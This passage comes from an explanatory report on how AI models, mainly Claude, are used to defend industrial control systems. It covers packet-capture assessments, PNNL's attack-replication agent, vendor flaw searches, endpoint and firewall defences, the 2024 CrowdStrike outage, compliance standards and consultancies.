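The hour for an expert to check the model's work is Insane Cyber's figure, as is the range of 40 to 120 hours for the work that AI can take over in an engagement. The 80 hours in the last row are an assumption, covering work such as travelling to the site, recording the traffic, interviewing staff and agreeing on changes. Insane Cyber has not published the real figure. The 120 hours seem to be Gunter's estimate, since the company did not describe an analyst doing the same investigation for comparison.

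An hour may be too little time for the expert to check the first pass. If it contains 200 claims, the expert has 18 seconds for each. If 1% of those claims are wrong, there are two errors to find, and the expert would have little chance of catching both without knowing which claims were doubtful. Insane Cyber considers a 1% error rate unacceptable in many plants.

Insane Cyber called the result "a solid first pass" but did not publish the findings or a count of the errors, so it is unclear what the model got right or wrong. The company did give examples from several sites, which may include this one.

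Some of the results are impressive. At one site, Claude first described the traffic only as TCP, a general method computers use to exchange data. After a person told it the traffic came from a historian, it went back and extracted the names of the stored readings. In another case, it began to decode a manufacturer's undocumented protocol, got stuck and named the manual it needed. Once it had the specification, it wrote a working decoder. Insane Cyber says such work normally takes weeks to months. Claude has also recovered parts of a PLC's program from recorded traffic, and at a mine it found systems the operators did not know they had.

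The company's examples of mistakes mostly involve a wrong guess early on. A model given unexplained data from a mine's powerhouse may identify equipment common in electricity grids and misclassify the site as a substation. If the task is to write a tabletop exercise for the mine, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, the model may then write the whole exercise for the wrong kind of site.

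Port numbers cause a similar problem. A port number identifies which program on a computer should receive a message, and analysts often use it to guess the protocol. Port 102 is ambiguous because both Siemens controllers and a common substation protocol use it.

### One recording, three answers

Gunter's *Three Reports, One PCAP, and What AI Discipline Actually Looks Like* describes a more informative trial. Insane Cyber made three AI-assisted assessments of one packet capture from a critical infrastructure facility, whose equipment came from about six manufacturers and had accumulated over more than 20 years. Two assessments used Valkyrie with different methods. For the third, the company gave the file to Claude through Cowork, an Anthropic product in which Claude works with a user's files, and simply asked for an assessment.

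According to Insane Cyber's *AI for OT Practitioners*, Valkyrie "wraps Claude" in a step-by-step method. The trial therefore probably compared three ways of directing Claude, although Gunter did not give the model versions.

About 80% of the application data in the capture went through a non-standard port. Wireshark, a free program many analysts use to read captures, could not identify the protocol. Each of the three assessments confidently attributed the protocol to a different manufacturer. Insane Cyber learned which was right only when it compared the traffic with a capture from a laboratory running the actual product.

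Gunter did not reveal which assessment was right. Because the three assessments gave three different names, at least two were wrong, including at least one of the Valkyrie runs. Insane Cyber now uses the trial to sell Valkyrie, but its sales page omits that two of the three runs used the product.

If the report wrongly attributes Rockwell equipment to Siemens, for example, the operator reads Siemens's advisories, perhaps plans a shutdown for a patch that does not apply, and leaves the flaw in the Rockwell equipment unpatched.

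Of the three runs, only the correct one checked whether the port appeared in the manufacturer's official port list. The check would probably take a person a few minutes.

Decoding the traffic also turned up problems that the simpler runs missed:

| What the decoded traffic showed | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| A computer sent hundreds of write commands to controllers in another part of the network. The controllers rejected most of them but accepted some | This computer should not have been writing to controllers at all, so either someone had set it up wrongly or an intruder was using it |
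| Names in the SCADA traffic revealed that the facility had functions the analysts had missed | Different regulations applied, and the severity of several findings changed |
| Billing meters repeatedly reported that they could not synchronise their clocks | Wrong times could affect bills and make it harder to reconstruct the order of events after an attack |

The write commands are the most important of these. The same kind of message raised the water tank's switch-off level to 9 metres, and a report that treated the protocol as unreadable would have missed the write commands.

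### Gunter's explanation

Gunter attributes the differences to the process around the model, since all three runs produced readable, technical reports. Insane Cyber's own process has 11 to 15 stages. The model must finish listing the devices before it draws conclusions from the list, and people must decide which equipment matters most before anyone rates a finding as severe.

Valkyrie also labels each claim as observed, inferred or assumed. In the water plant, "the laptop sent a program to the PLC at 2:40" would be an observation, because an analyst can find the packets. "The laptop belongs to a contractor" might be an inference from its behaviour, and "the contractor was doing maintenance" might be an assumption. Each report lists the rejected explanations and anything the model did not examine. If the model predicts physical danger, the claim goes to a licensed engineer.

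Gunter wants people to take part between the stages as well as at the end. This seems right, because an engineer who sees the site wrongly called a "substation" in the first stage can correct it in a sentence, but may have to throw away most of a finished report on the wrong kind of site. If the plant takes half a day to answer at each of four stages, the assessment takes at least two days. That is much longer than ten minutes, but still much faster than 120 hours of an analyst's work, which is three working weeks. It is unclear whether the ten-minute first pass went through these stages.

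The explanation is plausible, but one capture is very little evidence for it. Insane Cyber reported one run of each kind, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a careful method identifies protocols correctly 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. In a single comparison, the careful method would do better 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), the careless one would do better 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5), and the other half would be ties. Insane Cyber would need dozens of captures to tell the two methods apart reliably.

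The labels also need testing, because a model that misidentifies a protocol may label its guess as an observation. The reader would then trust the guess more than if it had no label.

### What Claude is allowed to read

By default, Valkyrie lets the model look up network addresses, ports, traffic patterns and alerts, but does not give it the raw packets. A customer can choose to let it read the full contents. Insane Cyber says that Anthropic does not train its models on customers' data, and that data from sensitive sites stays on the site's own systems until the company has removed the sensitive details.

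This is a reasonable answer to operators who do not want to send plant data to a cloud service, but it probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The write commands, the names and the clock errors were all in the contents of the messages. With the default settings, Claude could presumably learn of them only if Valkyrie's own decoders could parse the protocol, and ordinary tools could not read the protocol that made up most of the traffic.

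Cygnet works at sites with no internet connection, so teams there can't use Claude. If the owner agreed, a team could take the recording to an office and analyse it with Claude. Otherwise, the remote sites most short of experts also have to do without the model.

### The national laboratory's experiment

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used simulated attacks on a water treatment plant to test Claude on a different defensive task. After a break-in, other operators often receive only a written description of the attack. Someone has to rebuild it and run it in a safe place to find out whether their defences would stop it. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that this usually takes weeks of work and costs tens of thousands of dollars.

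PNNL built an AI agent called ALOHA around Claude. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and the agent turns the description into steps and carries them out in order with tools the researchers prepared. ALOHA works alongside Caldera, the non-profit MITRE's free software for simulating attacks. If a step fails, the agent looks for a fix or another way to reach the same goal. The target has no connection to outside systems, so defenders can change a protection and safely repeat the attack.

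PNNL operates the simulated plant for CISA. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the researchers ran the simulation in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4. In three hours, the agent rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps, which PNNL estimated would otherwise have taken multiple weeks. If that means two to four 40-hour weeks, the agent was roughly 27 to 53 times as fast.

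This is a smaller ratio than Insane Cyber's 720, but it is probably more meaningful. PNNL's three hours ended with an attack that ran against the simulated plant, while Insane Cyber's ten minutes ended with a draft that an expert still had to check. (PNNL at one point describes the three hours as the time needed to defend the plant, but its comparison with weeks concerns rebuilding the attack. Repairing any weaknesses would take longer.)

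Mistakes are also much easier to catch in PNNL's task, because the agent gets an error when a step in a simulated attack fails and can try again. If Claude attributes a protocol in a packet capture to the wrong manufacturer, no error appears, and the report looks just as good as a correct one. PNNL's result is therefore only weak evidence that Claude can analyse traffic reliably.

PNNL and Anthropic published results from one simulated plant and did not say how often the agent failed. The three hours do not appear to include the time researchers spent building ALOHA and its tools. Sonnet 4 is far behind current models, so repeating the test with a newer one would probably be faster, but better models also help intruders like the one in Monterrey.

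SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported that the researchers next want to use ALOHA to test whether a patch removes a flaw. That could be more useful to the CIDP than another way to find flaws, because the program's partners may soon have more proposed repairs than they can check. The researchers also hope to release ALOHA as open-source software but need approval first.

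### What a better test would measure

Insane Cyber evaluated its own product on data that nobody else can examine. It has good reason to keep the data private, because a packet capture can reveal how to attack a plant. But outsiders cannot tell whether the three assessments contained other errors, or whether the company chose this capture because it made a good story.

Researchers have run more open tests on easier questions. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, 2026) tests whether a general-purpose language model can classify exchanges from two public collections of Modbus traffic as normal or critical. Without any extra training, the model did about as well as strong detectors trained for the task. This suggests that language models can judge industrial messages once someone has decoded them. The paper does not test whether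 a model can recognise an unknown protocol or describe a whole plant.

*Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (2026) offers a way to grade more detailed answers. Its method asks several models the same questions about a capture and compares their replies with answers computed by PyShark, a tool that reads captures using Wireshark's decoders. This should catch explanations that sound convincing but contradict the packets. However, the method cannot supply the right answer for a protocol that Wireshark does not recognise, and the hardest question in Insane Cyber's trial involved such a protocol.

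For that, testers need equipment they have already identified. They could record traffic from a laboratory plant, hide a few known problems in it, such as an unauthorised write command, and keep the answers from the people being tested. Gunter explained how to do some of this in Nexus Podcast's *Dan Gunter on Creating Malicious OT Test Data to Train Security Tools* (2026), where he described using emulators to produce malicious test traffic on a fairly small budget.

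The testers could then give each recording to experts working alone, experts using Claude directly and experts using Valkyrie, and repeat the AI runs several times. They should count the hidden problems each group missed, the false claims it made and how often a claim labelled "observed" was wrong. They should time each expert from receiving the recording to being willing to sign the report, which would include the checking and corrections that the ten-minute figure leaves out. Somebody other than Insane Cyber or Anthropic should grade the reports without knowing which group wrote which.

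The CIDP would be a good place to run such a test. Rockwell and Hitachi could record traffic from their own controllers and relays, with no customer secrets in it, and they would know the right answers. Insane Cyber does not appear to have described its role in the program or published any results from it.

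## CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks: the office computers and the boundary with the plant

CrowdStrike, of Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto Networks, of Santa Clara, California, mostly protect ordinary companies' computers, networks and cloud services. CrowdStrike is best known for Falcon, a platform built around software installed on each protected device, and Palo Alto for its firewalls. They belong in an industrial program because attackers often start in the office, where any of hundreds of people might open a malicious email attachment. The intruders in Ukraine and Monterrey both started in the office.

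From an office computer, an attacker typically collects passwords and looks for a machine that is allowed to connect to the plant, such as an engineer's laptop or a remote-access server. Defenders have a chance to notice while this is happening, but AI may be shortening that time. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, Palo Alto's research and incident-response arm, described a case in which an attacker used AI to exploit 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in ten hours. He estimated that people would normally need two weeks, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Unit 42 was still investigating, and Rubin did not describe an industrial victim.

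### Colonial Pipeline

Attackers can stop an industrial operation without reaching its controllers. Colonial Pipeline carries fuel about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey, and in 2021 it supplied roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In late April of that year, criminals working with the ransomware group DarkSide logged in through a VPN account that Colonial no longer used but had never disabled. The account required only a password. The intruders copied about 100 gigabytes of data, and on 7 May they encrypted office computers and demanded a ransom.

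An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m., and Colonial stopped the whole pipeline within little more than an hour. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the US Senate that the company did not know how far the attackers had got and wanted to keep them away from the control systems. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached those systems. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May. By then, drivers had emptied many petrol stations in the south-east.

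Colonial's managers had to decide within an hour, and stopping was probably the right choice given what they knew. With good records from its computers and a well-guarded boundary, the company might have been able to show that nothing had crossed into the pipeline's network, and kept pumping. (It might still have stopped for commercial reasons, since press reports said the attack had also disrupted billing.)

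### How an endpoint agent catches an intruder

Part of CrowdStrike's agent runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see programs start, files change and network connections open. The agent checks these events on the computer and sends them to CrowdStrike's cloud, where the company compares them with events from other customers. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its statement on joining Project Glasswing, CrowdStrike says it handles a trillion events a day.

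Many of these events look harmless on their own. Suppose a billing clerk at the water utility opens an infected invoice:

| Time | Event on the clerk's laptop | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Word opens a document from an email | Normal |
| 9:02 | Word starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands | Unusual |
| 9:03 | PowerShell downloads a program from an unfamiliar website | Suspicious, though some installers do this |
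| 9:05 | The new program reads the memory where Windows keeps login details | Very suspicious |
| 9:11 | The laptop tries to log in to the plant's remote-access server | Normal for an engineer, odd for a billing clerk |

The agent can stop the program at 9:03 or 9:05. If it doesn't, an analyst who sees the alert at 9:07 can isolate the laptop. The agent then blocks every network connection except its own link to CrowdStrike, which the analyst uses to investigate. The clerk loses a morning's work, but the attacker is cut off before trying to reach the plant.

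An agent is less useful against someone who logs in from their own computer with a stolen password, as the intruders did at Colonial. The attacker's computer has no agent, so the first evidence of the intrusion may be what they do on the company's servers. Attackers also look for devices that can't run an agent, such as cameras and VPN equipment.

### Where an agent can run in a plant

Plants contain many ordinary computers. CrowdStrike says its agent can run on engineering workstations, historian and backup servers, SCADA systems and some operator screens, as long as they use a supported version of Windows or Linux. Its industrial product, Falcon for XIoT, also uses these computers to discover and monitor nearby devices that have no agent. In the water plant, CrowdStrike could protect the SCADA server and the engineer's laptop, the two machines an intruder would most want to control.

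A PLC usually can't run an agent. It has the manufacturer's own operating system, little spare memory and firmware that customers can't add programs to. It also has to finish each pass through its logic on time. If a PLC has 10 milliseconds for a pass and needs 7, an agent that used another 5 would make every pass late. Nozomi's sensor can run inside Mitsubishi's controllers because Mitsubishi built in support for it.

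Even on a Windows machine, an agent could slow down or block control software. CrowdStrike therefore has equipment makers test its agent's effect on performance, compatibility, real-time operation, security policy and communication. More than a dozen have validated it. Validation matters to operators because a manufacturer may refuse to support a SCADA server that runs unapproved software. But each validation applies to the version tested, and CrowdStrike updates the agent's detection rules all the time.

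### A firewall that reads industrial commands

A firewall sits between two networks and controls which traffic may pass. A simple one filters by address and port number. It might let an office computer that prepares daily reports reach the PLC on port 502, the usual port for Modbus, but the computer could then send commands to change a setting as well as requests to read the water level.

Palo Alto's firewalls also inspect the contents of the messages. They recognise Modbus and many other industrial protocols by their structure, and for Modbus they can distinguish a read from a write. The utility can then set rules like these at the boundary:

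| Sender | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Office reporting computer | Read the PLC's water level | Allow |
| Office reporting computer | Change a PLC register | Block and raise an alert |
| Contractor who has passed a second login check | Connect to the engineer's workstation during booked hours | Allow |
| Any other office computer | Connect to anything in the plant | Block |

If an intruder took over the reporting computer and tried to set the switch-off level to 9 metres, the firewall would block the command. Many operators are stricter and keep a copy of the plant's readings in a buffer zone between the two networks, so that no office computer contacts a PLC.

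These rules only cover traffic that crosses the firewall. A laptop plugged into a spare network port beside the PLC bypasses the boundary, unless the utility has another firewall inside the plant. An intruder who controls the SCADA server is also hard to stop, because the server is supposed to send write commands. If a manufacturer uses an undocumented protocol, the firewall may have to allow or block all of it.

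Attackers can get in through the firewall itself. In April 2024 Palo Alto disclosed a flaw in its firewall software that let attackers run commands on some firewalls without a password. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10. A plant that relies on a single Palo Alto firewall at its boundary therefore has a strong interest in how well the company checks its code.

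### Shielding a device that nobody can patch

A firewall can also protect a device from a known flaw by blocking the traffic that would exploit it. Palo Alto and others call this virtual patching, and it is one kind of compensating control.

Every Modbus message on an Ethernet network includes a count of the bytes that follow, which the standard limits to 254. Suppose the water plant's PLC uses this count without checking it, and crashes when a message gives a count of 60,000. Fixing the PLC requires new firmware, which may be a year away or may never come. Meanwhile, the firewall can drop any Modbus message with a count above 254. Correct messages never exceed that limit, so the rule should not interfere with the plant.

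Most flaws are harder for a firewall to block, because an attack may look almost the same as a legitimate command or travel inside an encrypted connection the firewall can't read. Even when the firewall blocks an attack, the flaw remains in the PLC, so anyone who gets behind the firewall can still use it.

Blocking rules also tend to come late, because a security company normally writes one after a flaw becomes public, when attackers can read about it too. Palo Alto's newer product, Advanced Virtual Patching, is meant to protect customers earlier, with rules for flaws that Palo Alto discovers itself or that software makers disclose to it before the public. The company distributes these rules in a form it calls "vaulted protection", which is meant to stop attackers from working out the flaw from the rule.

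Palo Alto Networks promises protection within hours, according to Fierce Network's *Palo Alto*. Rich Campagna, a senior vice president, said that a manufacturer takes 30 to 90 days after disclosure to produce a patch, and a business takes about 55 more to install it. That leaves systems exposed for 85 to 145 days, and a plant may take much longer. Palo Alto also says the product needs no reboot or maintenance window. This is probably true of the regular rule updates, but upgrading a firewall to the new software version that supports them would normally require a restart.

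The approach depends on manufacturers sharing flaws early. On 19 August 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) launched the Frontier AI Critical Defense Program, in which equipment makers, software companies and others work with it on virtual patches. The name is easy to confuse with that of Anthropic's CIDP, which began seven weeks later. Anthropic takes part in both. Palo Alto's program adds OpenAI and Mitsubishi Electric to existing collaborations with companies such as Siemens. Palo Alto might therefore be able to shield a Siemens controller, even though neither of the CIDP's equipment makers can patch one.

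### Three searches for flaws

Both companies were launch partners of Project Glasswing and have since published more numbers than any of the industrial specialists or equipment makers. Their three searches counted quite different things:

| | CrowdStrike's search | Palo Alto's product scan | Palo Alto's NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43 open-source products | More than 130 of its own products | 3,915 open-source projects |
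| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Several, not named |
| Time | Days | About a month | Two months |
| Result | More than 2,400 findings | 75 flaws | 14,090 findings |
| Checking | Automated tests with human oversight; full human review unfinished | Confirmed, with patches available | Automated replay of each attack, then a final review |

CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* gives the most useful result for anyone planning to use Claude, because it shows how much the method affects the share of false alarms. With a generic method, nearly 80% of the findings were false alarms. CrowdStrike cut this to about 20% by building a harness that first worked out which code an attacker could reach, then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw. To find 100 real flaws, a reviewer would have to check about 500 reports with the generic method and 125 with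 the harness.

That greatly reduces the work of checking findings, but a strict filter may also discard real flaws, and CrowdStrike gave no count of those. It rated 26% of its findings high or critical, and about half of the confirmed ones came with working attack code. The severity table lists 72 critical, 552 high, 888 medium, 744 low and 144 informational findings, which are exactly 3%, 23%, 37%, 31% and 6% of 2,400. CrowdStrike probably calculated these counts from rounded percentages, so they are less precise than they look.

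The software included browsers, databases and network infrastructure, but CrowdStrike did not list industrial control software as a category. Some of the libraries may well be inside industrial products, but the results don't show how well the harness would work on PLC firmware.

Palo Alto's scan of its own products produced far fewer findings, but the company had confirmed and dealt with them. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 13 May, reports 26 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covering 75 issues. Attackers were not using any of them. Lee Klarich, the chief product officer, told Axios (*Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, 2026) that the models stood out for combining several flaws into one working attack, which earlier AI systems struggled to do.

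The size of the increase depends on what one counts. The guide puts the usual volume at fewer than five catalogue entries a month, so 26 is more than a fivefold rise. Axios put it at 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month, so 75 is a rise of 7.5 to 15 times. SecurityWeek also used 5 to 10, but for advisories. Palo Alto published 26 advisories, so the rise might be as small as 2.6 times. *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, a flyingpenguin blog post, argued that the company's own advisory data contradicts the guide in at least three ways. The 75 flaws seem real, but the multiple is too uncertain to support a claim about Claude, especially since an OpenAI model was also involved.

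NOVA, Palo Alto's automated system for finding flaws in open-source code, provides better evidence about combining models. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports that in a test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. If that pattern holds for industrial software, a CIDP partner that used only Claude would miss many flaws that another company's model could find.

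Some of this difference may be chance. A model can find different flaws in two runs on the same code, and Unit 42 did not report how much the findings from two runs of one model would overlap. Checking this would take little effort and would help partners decide whether to buy a second model or run Claude again.

NOVA also found a different mix of flaws than older automated tools do. Only about 8% were memory errors, calculation mistakes or ways to overload a program, which the older tools already find well. Most of the rest were logic mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user may open a file. In the 39 projects written in C and C++, however, memory and resource errors dominated. Controller firmware commonly uses these languages, so it probably resembles those projects more than the thousands of web packages that make up most of the study.

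### Claude in the two companies' products

CrowdStrike uses Claude in its products as well as for research. On 30 April, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was adding Claude Opus 4.7 to three parts of Falcon: the part that finds and ranks a customer's weaknesses, the part that automates responses to attacks, and AgentWorks, which customers use to build their own security agents. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) said customers would be able to run those agents from inside Claude, with limited permissions and human approval. An analyst at the water utility could ask Claude to investigate the clerk's laptop, and could then approve isolating it.

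CrowdStrike also leads Project QuiltWorks, a coalition that helps companies find and fix flaws with AI. CrowdStrike reported that one large customer identified nearly 45 million vulnerabilities within hours. The public catalogue has only a few hundred thousand entries, so the count presumably includes the same flaw once for every computer that has it. For example, 300,000 computers with 150 flaws each would produce that total. The count is fairly weak evidence of what AI can discover, though it is good evidence that nobody can patch everything.

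CrowdStrike uses models from OpenAI and NVIDIA in QuiltWorks as well as Claude. It also sells both Claude and a competitor to it. On 1 September, the day before it announced the Claude integration, CrowdStrike launched SafeMind, its own family of security models built with NVIDIA, and advertised it as cheaper and more protective than a generic frontier model (CrowdStrike, 2026).

In May, Palo Alto said it intended to build frontier models into its products to scan code and security settings, but it does not appear to have announced an industrial product based on Claude. Neither company appears to have described what it will do in the CIDP or published any results from it.

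Anthropic's wider plans do suggest a role for such companies. In August it began offering Claude Mythos 5 to defenders through partners' security tools, including some that utilities use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). This arrangement gives users little direct contact with the model, which reduces the risk of misuse.

### The update of July 2024

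The outage CrowdStrike accidentally caused in 2024 is the best argument against letting these companies change critical systems quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a routine update with new detection rules. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

The new rules required the agent to examine 21 pieces of information, but the agent's code supplied only 20. When the agent tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory outside the list. An ordinary program that does this usually closes, but part of CrowdStrike's agent runs in the kernel, so Windows itself stopped. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such updates had a bug of its own and passed the file. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because no previous rule used the last item.

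CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed again each time they started. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If a utility had a Windows operator station at each of 60 unstaffed sites, and three technicians who could each visit four sites a day, visiting them all would take five days.

The town's water pump would have kept running because it doesn't need the SCADA server. But the operators would have had to drive out to read the water level, and they could not have seen a real attack on their screens.

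CrowdStrike has since fixed its checker and now tests updates more thoroughly, and the agent checks that it has the right number of inputs. The company releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and lets customers choose whether a machine gets them early, late or only when they allow it. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the computers it crashed, that first stage would have taken down 85,000, which is still bad but far easier to repair. By 2025 CrowdStrike had also developed a way for the agent to detect repeated crashes and restart in a safe mode.

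In a staged release, the last computers to receive a rule are also the last to be protected. An office laptop should probably get new rules within the hour, since ransomware can spread that fast and a crashed laptop does little harm. A SCADA server can wait a day or two. If the plant has a spare server, it should update at a different time from the main one, so that a bad file can't disable both.

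Palo Alto's virtual patches raise the same problem. A faulty blocking rule wouldn't crash the PLC, but it might block the operator's legitimate commands at every plant that received it within the same few hours. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent, because the operator may not know what traffic a vaulted rule blocks. An operator who knew that a rule dropped Modbus messages of more than 254 bytes could check it against a recording of the plant's traffic in an afternoon. The utility could first run each new rule in alert-only mode, then switch on blocking after a few quiet days. That would give up some of the speed Palo Alto is selling, but would still be much faster than waiting for a firmware patch.

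## Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen: the consultancies

The four consultancies mostly sell people's time, while seven of the other founding partners sell equipment, software or monitoring to utilities. A utility hires a consultancy to work out what it needs, and often to install and run it.

The product companies do some of this too: Rockwell sells assessments, and Dragos and Insane Cyber investigate break-ins. But a consultancy also takes on jobs that no single product covers, such as separating a plant's network from the office network. Palo Alto can supply the firewall, but someone still has to find every connection between the two networks, decide which ones the plant needs, give some machines new addresses and switch everything over on a night when the operators can run the pump by hand. If they overlook the link that sends chlorine readings to the laboratory, the laboratory will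 stop receiving them.

Consultancies also run tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a hypothetical emergency. If a pump will not stop early on a Sunday morning, for example, they work out who is allowed to disconnect the plant from the office network and whether that person can be reached. It helps to have discussed this beforehand, since Colonial Pipeline's managers had to make a similar decision in about an hour.

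Consultants also do less interesting work that takes more hours, such as planning patching projects across hundreds of devices, gathering evidence for inspectors and filling empty posts. A small utility might have only one person who understands both the pumps and the network, and need cover when that person is away.

### An assessment from start to finish

Most of these jobs begin with an assessment. Suppose the town's utility hires a consultancy to examine the water plant over eight weeks. The work usually goes through roughly these steps:

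| Step | Where a model such as Claude could help | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the scope | Draft the list of documents to request | Decide what nobody may touch and who can stop the work |
| Read the documents | Read firewall settings and find contradictions between the diagrams and device lists | Explain why an odd rule exists |
| Visit the site | Very little, apart from reading labels in photographs | Open cabinets, follow cables, record traffic and talk to operators |
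| Compare the plant with a standard | Match each requirement to the evidence and list the gaps | Judge whether the evidence is good enough |
| Rank the problems | Suggest routes an attacker might take | Work out what would physically happen |
| Write the remediation plan | Produce a first draft | Set the budget, book shutdowns and accept the remaining risk |

During scoping, the utility would probably forbid active scans of the PLC that runs the pump. The consultants would then ask for a list of everyone with remote access, a backup of the PLC's program, the firewall's configuration and the network diagram, which is often years out of date.

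The site visit shows how much the documents leave out. In the cabinet beside the pump, the consultants might find a cellular modem that a contractor installed in 2018 to check the pump from home. The modem isn't in any document, and its traffic never passes through the switch that the consultants are recording, so Claude can't find it from the files. The consultants might also notice that somebody has left the PLC's key in the position that allows program changes.

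Claude is more useful back in the office. The plant's firewall might have 1,200 rules. One lets office computers connect to the historian, and another lets the historian write to the PLC. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but together they could let an intruder on an office computer change the tank's switch-off level.

Ordinary software can find such routes too. It calculates every path the rules permit and gives the same answer each time, which a language model may not. Dragos bought Network Perception, which makes such software, in January 2025. Claude probably adds more when the question involves ordinary language. For example, a note beside a rule might read "temporary, remove after March 2019", or the utility's written procedure might let contractors connect only during booked hours while the firewall lets them in at any time. It would be sensible to let Claude run the path-finding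 software and explain the results.

Ranking the problems takes engineers who know the plant. For example, the consultants may worry most about a chlorine pump until the chemist points out that it can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. The operators may also know that the float switch meant to stop the tank from overflowing has been stuck since the spring, in which case replacing it would protect the tank better than most software patches would.

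The final plan gives each repair an owner, a cost and a date. Turning the key takes a minute and removing the modem takes a morning. Rewriting the two firewall rules might take a week with testing, and a new PLC has to wait for next year's shutdown.

Drafting such a plan is the easiest step to hand to a model, but a convincing draft can hide serious mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that cited nonexistent papers and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. A remediation plan might similarly cite a firmware release that Rockwell never made, or a requirement that the standard does not contain. An engineer would discover the first mistake when trying to download the release, but the second might lead to a shutdown at the utility before anyone noticed.

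### NERC CIP and IEC 62443

In the US power sector, much of this work helps companies meet the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC CIP), which are binding on companies that own or run the high-voltage grid. Each company sorts its control systems by how badly their loss would affect the grid. The more important systems need a guarded network boundary, records of every configuration and a rehearsed incident plan. Regulators audit the companies and can fine them. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations.

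For those more important systems, the company must check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to its equipment. It then has another 35 days to install each patch or write a plan, with dates, to reduce the risk another way. A flaw that Claude finds in a relay creates no duty under the patching rule until the manufacturer releases a patch. If the number of relevant patches rises from 20 a month to 100, the company has five times as many to evaluate and document. Consultancies already do a lot of this paperwork. Claude could plausibly read the advisories and draft the entries, though an entry recording a check that nobody made would be worse than a missing entry.

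The standards also require companies to protect information that an attacker could use against these systems, such as detailed network maps. Revised rules that took effect in January 2024 make it easier to keep such information in a cloud service, but the company still has to control who can read it, so a consultant can't simply paste a customer's substation map into Claude.

NERC CIP does not cover water utilities or most local power lines. A 2018 law requires US water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, every five years. It is much less specific about what they must do afterwards.

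IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for industrial control systems in any sector. It covers operators, the companies that service their plants and the manufacturers of the equipment. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An operator divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment that need similar protection, and controls the links between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4:

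| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack by simple means, with general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack by someone with industrial skills and moderate resources |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources |

The water utility might choose level 3 for the zone with the chlorine pump and level 2 for the computer that prepares daily reports.

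AI may make the difference between levels 2 and 3 less useful. The intruder in Monterrey seems to have had general skills, and Claude supplied enough industrial knowledge to recognise the gateway. If models can supply the rest of that knowledge, an operator who chose level 2 because its likely attackers knew nothing about plants may have set its target too low. The Monterrey intruder failed at the login page, so the case doesn't prove that old targets are wrong, but it is a reason to reconsider them. A consultancy could test the assumption behind those targets by giving a tester with no industrial experience access to Claude and a simulated plant.

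### Accenture

Accenture is the largest of the four, with about 814,000 people and revenue of $74 billion in the year to August 2026. When it agreed to buy a majority of Dragos, Accenture put its security revenue at $10 billion for fiscal 2025, up from $700 million in 2016. It did not say how much of that came from industrial plants. It estimated the whole market for OT security services at $7 billion, so the industrial share is probably fairly small.

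Accenture built its industrial practice partly by buying specialist firms, including Cimation in 2015 and Revolutionary Security in 2020. The Dragos purchase adds software to its services. Accenture can now assess a plant, install Dragos's monitoring and supply the staff who respond to the alerts.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture expanded their partnership. Anthropic announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, about 4% of the workforce. Accenture would also make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of developers. Anthropic also planned to put Claude into Accenture's Innovation Hubs, where clients can try out AI systems before using them across the business. The agreement targeted large companies in general, but a hub with a few real controllers and relays would suit the CIDP well.

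Cyber.AI, which Accenture built on Claude and launched in March 2026, is the closest thing to a joint security product. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reports that Accenture had already used it on its own global IT systems, covering 1,600 applications and more than 500,000 APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Scans that used to take three to five days took less than an hour.

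That is at least 72 times as fast. To its credit, Accenture tried the product on itself before asking clients to trust it. But the figure measures only the time to get a scan's results, not how many results were right or how long the repairs took. The systems were also office systems, which Accenture can scan during working hours without worrying that a pump will stop.

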